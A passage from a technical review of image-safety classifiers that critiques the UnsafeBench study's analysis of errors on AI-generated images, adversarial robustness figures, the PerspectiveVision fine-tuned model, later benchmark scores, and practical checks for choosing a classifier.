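As the Spam case suggests, the two sources returned different pictures for the same keywords, so a gap in scores between them can come from the subject as well as from the generator. Better statistics can't fix this, but separate error rates for each source would at least remove the effect of the mix of safe and unsafe images. One could then compute the calibrated F1 in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which sets the same base rate for every test set, or balanced accuracy, which is the mean of recall and the share of safe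 images passed. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the latter for AI judges.

### Artistic style and grids

To find out why classifiers misjudged AI-generated images, Qu and colleagues collected the errors that three nudity classifiers made on Sexual images and that Q16 and GPT-4V made on Violence images. They used CLIP to turn each misclassified image into a vector, sorted the vectors into four clusters per source and type of error, and looked at the image nearest the centre of each cluster. Many of the AI-generated images that the classifiers had missed were artistic, such as painted nudes and fight scenes, and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures.

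This is a reasonable way to get ideas, but one picture stood for as many as 80 others. The clusters also contain only errors. If half of all the nudes on Lexica look like paintings, about half of the missed ones will too, even if style doesn't affect the classifiers' accuracy. Comparing error rates for painted and photographic nudes would have been more informative.

The team then ran a small experiment on 40 realistic unsafe photographs, 20 from each of the two categories, all of which the relevant classifiers had recognized. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each photograph as an oil painting at six strengths, and also rebuilt each one as grids of 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 smaller images. After they removed variants whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 of the 360 variants remained. NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally recognized fewer images as the style grew stronger and the grids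 finer.

Qu and colleagues say this confirms their hypothesis. It does support it, since each variant has the same subject as its original, which the main comparison lacks. Still, the evidence is thin:

- NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were relevant only to the sexual images and Q16 only to the violent ones. If the 17 originals were split about evenly, each classifier had eight or nine, and one changed answer moved its score by more than ten percentage points.
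- The classifiers had all the originals right, so any edit could only lower the score. A control edit, such as redrawing the photograph as another photograph, would have shown how much of the loss came from the painted style.
- Oil painting is one style among many on Lexica.

Lost detail may also be a simpler explanation for the grid result. CLIP shrinks its input to a small fixed size, so each picture in a 4×4 grid gets only a quarter of the width and height it would have on its own. A collage of real photographs would lose detail in the same way.

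Qu and colleagues judged images by content and intention regardless of style, but they acknowledge that it is an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in artistic form. A developer who wants to allow painted nudes would count some of these misses as correct.

### Adversarial changes

Qu and colleagues also claim that classifiers are easier to fool with AI-generated images. They tested this with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, too small to notice, computed to make a classifier err. They used three methods of computing these, plus random noise, and let no pixel value change by more than 0.01. For each classifier and image source, they drew three samples of 500 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of these images that the classifier still got right after the change.

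The paper's average includes random noise, which hardly affected any classifier, so the average makes all of them look more robust. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's results, leave out random noise.

| Classifier | Average, real-world | Average, AI-generated | Without noise, real-world | Without noise, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.417 | 0.357 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.507 | 0.408 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
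| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.413 | 0.355 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.507 | 0.444 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| NudeNet | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LLaVA | 0.725 | 0.666 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.563 | 0.634 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Six of the seven classifiers were less robust on AI-generated images than on real ones, and InstructBLIP was more robust. For most of the six, the gap is much larger than the variation between the three samples. The six include MultiHeaded, even though its F1 is better on AI-generated images. The robustness results are more consistent than the accuracy results.

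Qu and colleagues found that the conventional classifiers tended to be less confident about AI-generated images, even when they classified them correctly. When a classifier is less confident about an image, a smaller change to the image can flip its label between safe and unsafe. However, the samples weren't matched by category or label, so the lower confidence could again come from what the images show.

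For a conventional classifier the gap has little practical importance. The most effective of the three methods left all five with at most 0.3% of their answers correct, on either source. The differences in the table come from the two weaker methods. The two VLMs held up better, though an attacker has to steer a written answer instead of a single score, and part of their advantage may come from the difficulty of doing that. (PerspectiveVision, the team's fine-tuned LLaVA, was more robust still.)

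All three methods need access to the classifier's internals. Anyone can download the seven classifiers in the table, so an attacker would have that access if a platform used one of them unmodified. The team left out GPT-4V because its internals are private, so these results don't show how it would compare.

### Newer generators

Qu and colleagues list Lexica's heavy reliance on Stable Diffusion as a limitation. Newer generators produce more convincing photographs and legible text, so painted style and grids may matter less for their output. No study has repeated the UnsafeBench comparison with images from these generators, but three studies from 2026 cover parts of the question.

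Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, needed a classifier to measure how often seven generators produced unsafe images. Two were recent versions of Stable Diffusion, 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo variant. The other five, Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U, are language models that can also produce images. Two people labelled a random sample of 400 generated images with good agreement (a kappa of 0.786) and discussed their differences to settle the final labels. The Stable Diffusion filter agreed with these labels on 59.0% of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5% and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

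The ranking is useful, but these figures are weak evidence on whether newer images are harder to classify. The test included no real images for comparison. Leng and colleagues don't report how many of the 400 images were unsafe, and if 59% were safe, a program that labeled every image safe would have matched the filter's score. The labels covered MultiHeaded's five kinds of content, most of which the filter doesn't check for. Many of the prompts came from the study that produced MultiHeaded, so its 73.5% is closer to a measure of how well it handles new generators' images of familiar subjects.

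The choice of classifier affected the study's findings. Leng and colleagues report that the five language models produce more unsafe images than the two Stable Diffusion models, regardless of which classifier is used. On one set of detailed prompts, the Moderation API rated all five as worse. On the same prompts, however, MultiHeaded flagged 31% of Janus's images, less than the 38% and 34% it flagged for the two Stable Diffusion models.

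In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four safety classifiers on 7.94 million images from the generators FLUX and Midjourney v6 and on 1.5 million web photographs. At least one classifier flagged about 16% of the generated images and 6% of the photographs, and they conclude that the classifiers agree much more closely on real images. Most of the disagreement comes from one classifier, LlamaGuard-3, which flagged 12.8% of the generated images and 3.4% of the photographs. The other three each flagged between 1.2% and 2.4% of the generated images. Nobody labelled the images by hand, so it is unclear whether LlamaGuard-3's additional flags were correct or false alarms.

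Newer generators may also cause a problem that UnsafeBench barely covers. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on images that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as a diagram of a dangerous procedure or a forged record. The images came from 11 current generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro. Given only the image, five dedicated safety classifiers caught between 1.6% and 44% of 500 such images. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general safety policy, and 90.8% when it checked separately for each way an image could help cause harm. The large gain from changing the instructions suggests that the definition of harm was a bigger obstacle than the images' origin. A scan of a real forged document might well have got past the same classifiers, but Zhu and colleagues did not test any.

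## PerspectiveVision and choosing a classifier now

Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision to correct the weaknesses they had found, especially on AI-generated images. They named it after Google's Perspective API, which rates text for toxicity. They trained three versions on the UnsafeBench labels, and the best overall was a fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5, one of the VLMs they had tested earlier.

### Training with a changeable list of categories

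The team split UnsafeBench at random, with 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing. They fine-tuned LLaVA with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and the model then uses W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale, set here to 2. The shorter side of A and B was 128, so for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA trains about 6% as many numbers as the matrix contains. One pass over the training images was enough.

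Each training example had an image, a prompt and the desired answer. The prompt listed the unsafe categories with their definitions, and the answer gave a verdict and the category violated. For each example, the team dropped between one and ten irrelevant categories from the list and shuffled the rest.

They also added examples with flipped labels. For example, a picture of a knife attack that the labellers had put under Violence should be classified as "unsafe", with Violence as the category, when the prompt lists Hate, Violence and Spam. The same picture should be classified as "safe" when the prompt lists only Political, Health and Spam. A model that had only memorized what dangerous pictures look like would get the second example wrong, so the flipped examples push it to use the prompt's list of categories.

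The flips depend on knowing every category an image violates, but UnsafeBench records only the predominant one. If the knife attack is bloody, it may also belong under Shocking. Qu and colleagues say they made sure the flipped images were not unsafe in the listed categories, but don't explain how. If they relied on the recorded category, some examples taught the model to label gory pictures safe when Shocking was on the list. They also ran all their tests with the full list of eleven categories, so they never measured how well PerspectiveVision follows a shorter list.

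The other two versions leave CLIP unchanged and train something small on top of it:

- **Linear probing** feeds CLIP's vector for an image into eleven small networks, one per category. Each network learns to separate its own category from everything else, so a violent image counts as safe for the Hate network. (The name usually means a single layer, but these networks have a hidden layer too.)
- **Prompt learning** is Q16's method applied eleven times. It starts from sentences such as "This image is about something safe" and adjusts their vectors to fit the training images.

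In both versions, an image is unsafe if it violates any of the eleven categories.

### Results on six test sets

The team tested PerspectiveVision on the UnsafeBench test split and five external datasets, most of which developers had used to train earlier classifiers. They compared it with GPT-4V, two commercial filters and several ensembles of conventional classifiers. An ensemble flags an image if any of its members flags it. The table shows F1 scores. The bottom row is calculated from image counts and does not appear in the paper.

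| Classifier | UnsafeBench test | MultiHeaded images | SMID | NudeNet images | Self-harm | Violence | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 0.844 | 0.675 | 0.557 | 0.986 | 0.948 | 0.908 | 0.836 |
| Linear probing | 0.859 | 0.654 | 0.365 | 0.949 | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.771 |
| Prompt learning | 0.687 | 0.508 | 0.619 | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.577 | 0.532 | 0.991 | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.830 |
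| Q16 + MultiHeaded | 0.635 | 0.713 | 0.652 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.823 |
| Q16 + NudeNet | 0.585 | 0.611 | 0.642 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| All five conventional | 0.607 | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.938 | 0.817 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.515 | 0.522 | 0.343 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.299 | 0.689 |
| Microsoft filter | 0.475 | 0.539 | 0.332 | 0.988 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.745 |
| Flag every image | 0.55 | – | 0.49–0.73 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |

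On the UnsafeBench test split, linear probing and fine-tuned LLaVA both scored more than 0.12 higher than GPT-4V. They had an advantage because the training and test images came from the same searches and were labelled by the same three people. A trained classifier could learn the labellers' conventions, such as which pictures of casinos count as spam, while GPT-4V had only the written definitions. Linear probing seems to have learned little that carries over to SMID, where its score falls to 0.365.

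Fine-tuned LLaVA has the highest score over all six sets, and Qu and colleagues conclude that it generalizes best. Its lead over GPT-4V is only 0.006, but the make-up of the external sets is a bigger problem. According to the appendix of the preprint, the NudeNet set consists of 1,800 pornographic images, the self-harm set of 594 pictures of scars and hangings, and the violence set of 132 pictures of violent behaviour. None of the three contains a safe image, so a classifier can't raise a false alarm on them and would get a perfect score by flagging everything.

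The Microsoft filter shows how misleading this can be. It checks for "adult" and "racy" content, yet it scored 0.940 on the violence set, meaning it caught about 89% of pictures of things like guns and knives. It may simply flag many pictures of people. A test set that included harmless pictures of people would have shown whether it does.

Another problem with the SMID column is that the test seems to have included ambiguous images that should have been excluded. The appendix describes the same cutoffs that Q16's developers used, which leave 1,674 clear-cut images, but it gives the size of the set as 2,941, the whole database. Ensembles that include Q16 also score only about 0.65, although Q16 is 96% accurate on the clear-cut images. Flagging every image as unsafe would score 0.73 on the clear-cut images, or 0.49 if the ambiguous ones were included and counted as safe.

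The overall scores are higher than the unweighted averages of the six columns (0.82 for fine-tuned LLaVA and 0.78 for GPT-4V), so the team probably pooled all the images. Without the MultiHeaded images, a classifier that flagged every image in that pool would score between 0.72 and 0.81. So a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between classifiers that score about 0.83 is weak evidence that one is better.

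### Does it generalize to new AI-generated images?

Fine-tuned LLaVA scored 0.790 on AI-generated images according to the paper's table and 0.796 according to its text. Both figures combine the external MultiHeaded images with the Lexica images in the UnsafeBench test split, which closely resemble the training images. On the MultiHeaded images alone, the model scored 0.675.

This still beats GPT-4V's 0.577 and the 0.619 of the best ensemble that had not trained on any of these images (Q16 with the Stable Diffusion filter). The comparison could be slightly unfair to PerspectiveVision, which flags eleven kinds of content, while the dataset's labels cover only five. Flagging a picture of a hospital ward, for example, would count as a false alarm. On the other hand, members of the same research group labelled both datasets, and Stable Diffusion produced images for both. PerspectiveVision probably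 keeps a modest advantage on other images from 2022 and 2023 generators, but the test provides no evidence about later ones.

### Robustness

Fine-tuning made LLaVA much more robust to attacks. Under the same attacks as before, its average robust accuracy was 0.952 on the UnsafeBench test split and 0.912 on the MultiHeaded images, compared with about 0.7 without fine-tuning. Leaving out random noise lowers the two averages only to 0.94 and 0.89.

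The size of the gain is surprising because the team describes no training on perturbed images, the usual way to make a model robust. LLaVA also uses CLIP to process images, and the strongest of the three attacks defeated the CLIP-based classifiers almost completely. Fine-tuning may have made the model so confident that the slope of its error, which these attacks follow, became too small to guide them. If so, a stronger attack designed for this model might succeed. Where determined attackers are likely, it would be safer to test such an attack before relying on the published figures.

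### Later classifiers on UnsafeBench

Other developers have since used UnsafeBench to test their own classifiers. They often used different images, labels or measures, so a single ranking of their scores would be misleading. The widest comparison under one set of conditions is in *CompAgent* (Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025), which tested most of the models on the same 2,037 images, 777 of them unsafe, with all eleven categories in the policy. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from its precision and recall figures.

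| Classifier | F1 | Precision | Recall | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompAgent | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 19% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 28% |
| LlavaGuard, UnsafeBench policy | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 9% |
| Safe-CLIP | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 7% |
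| Claude Opus 4 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 2% |
| Flag every image | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 100% |

CompAgent is a system in which one language model chooses tools, such as object detectors, text readers and other safety classifiers, and a second model weighs their output against the policy. LlavaGuard is a VLM fine-tuned for image safety, and CompAgent uses it as one of its tools. CompAgent catches 70% of unsafe images and LlavaGuard catches 56%, while the two wrongly flag about the same share of safe images.

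The Claude models, by contrast, rank low because they apply a narrower definition of "unsafe" than the 2022 policy, even when given that policy. Claude Opus 4 has a far lower F1 than the rule that flags everything, but it flags only about one safe image in fifty. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

Classifiers trained for image safety tend to do best on their developers' own data. In the same study, LlavaGuard had an F1 of 0.91 on its own test images and 0.66 on UnsafeBench. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop for its classifier, from an accuracy of 0.920 on its own dataset to 0.714 on UnsafeBench. On UnsafeBench, GPT-4o scored 0.703, the largest LlavaGuard 0.616 and LlamaGuard-3 0.484.

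These accuracies aren't comparable to the F1 scores above. Xu and colleagues' results table doesn't show which split they used. They also treat UnsafeBench as a multi-class test, so a classifier may have had to identify the right category as well as whether the image was safe. If only the safe or unsafe verdict counted, a program that called every image safe would have had an accuracy of about 0.60. Ghosh and colleagues list an F1 of 0.50 for SafeVision, but they copied it from an earlier publication rather than running the model themselves.

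Changing the labels can move a score more than changing the model. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on Google's image classifier, relabelled parts of the UnsafeBench test split to fit Google's own policies, which left far fewer images labelled unsafe. Google's classifier then had an F1 of 88.6% on sexual content. Replacing LlavaGuard's original policy with Google's in the prompt raised its F1 from 63.0% to 80.0%. For violence and dangerous content, the paper reports only the share of safe images that each classifier passed.

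*KidsNanny* (2026), a later paper on a child-safety filter, reports an F1 of 76.7% for ShieldGemma 2 on all 1,054 UnsafeBench images in the Sexual category, with the original labels. Flagging every image would score slightly higher, at 78.6%. The paper also attributes a score of 64.2% to ShieldGemma 2's developers, but they reported 88.6%. ShieldGemma 2 therefore has three different scores for sexual content on nominally the same benchmark.

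*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports the highest recent score, from a test of several newer classifiers on 2,037 UnsafeBench images. Its own model, PerceptGuard, had an F1 of 84.7%, compared with 81.8% for GuardReasoner-Omni, 75.2% for Shieldstral, 71.7% for SingGuard, 35.4% for Nemotron and 23.3% for Qwen3-Omni, a general model. PerceptGuard's result is almost the same as the 84.4% that LLaVA reached after fine-tuning on UnsafeBench. Whether this and the other high scores represent progress depends on whether those models also trained on UnsafeBench images.

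*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) sensibly includes a score from another publication only if the task, split, positive class and definition of F1 are compatible, and otherwise leaves the cell blank. Under this rule, few of the scores in this section could appear in the same table.

### What to check before choosing

A buyer should write down what they want to block, label a few hundred of their own images by that policy, and include the policy in the prompt if the classifier accepts one. Some classifiers accept a new policy but don't follow it. Xu and colleagues found that LlavaGuard caught none of the images in two external sets, one of hangings and one of weapons, although it did well on familiar categories. PerspectiveVision's label flip is a good quick test for this problem. The buyer can give the classifier the same image twice, once with the relevant category in the policy and once without, and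 check whether the answer changes.

**False alarms on ordinary images.** A sample of the platform's own harmless uploads is easy to collect and gives a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate than UnsafeBench's safe images, which are unusually hard. If a classifier flags none of 300 such uploads, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Where unsafe uploads are rare, even 1% may be too high, and confirming a lower rate requires a larger sample.

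Many classifiers output a probability, and the buyer picks the cutoff above which an image counts as unsafe. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven open VLMs with cutoffs chosen to flag at most 5% of the safe images in UnsafeBench's training split. On the test split, the models flagged about 6% of safe images and caught only about 30% of unsafe ones. (The prompts asked for a verdict without defining "unsafe", which probably hurt recall.) With the same cutoffs on another benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, the models flagged 16% to 17% of safe images. Buyers therefore need to check a cutoff on the kind of images their classifier will screen.

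Weng and colleagues also rephrased the prompt in 15 ways without changing the task, and the probability for a single image varied with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. Averaging over the 15 versions gave more reliable probabilities when no labelled images were available. With labels from the same source, one well-chosen and recalibrated prompt did better with a fifteenth as many queries, but on HoliSafe-Bench the recalibrated average was better for six of the seven models. This supports using several prompts, as Qu and colleagues recommend, mainly for buyers whose images differ from the labelled images they have.

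Anyone filtering AI-generated images should test classifiers on output from the generators their users have now. In late 2026 these include GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2, Grok Imagine Image 2.0, Seedream 5.0 Lite and Wan 2.7 Image, all of which Zhu and colleagues used in their study. Shieldstral and ShieldGemma 2, which do fairly well on some versions of UnsafeBench, were among the five dedicated classifiers that missed more than half of the harmful images in that study. The test images should cover nudity, gore and any other harms the buyer cares about, such as forged documents.

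**Speed and cost.** Xu and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per image for SafeVision when it explains its verdict, 0.07 seconds when it gives only a label, and 5 seconds for GPT-4o. Processing a million images one after another would take about 87 hours, 18 hours and 58 days respectively. An agent such as CompAgent can take up to ten steps before its final verdict, so it suits a small number of disputed images better than a stream of uploads. Smaller models aren't always faster. In the same measurements, Q16 took 0.56 seconds, longer than the eight-billion-parameter SafeVision. Timings depend on the software and hardware, so a buyer should repeat them on their own machines. The budget should also include human review, which can easily cost more than the computing if the classifier raises many false alarms.
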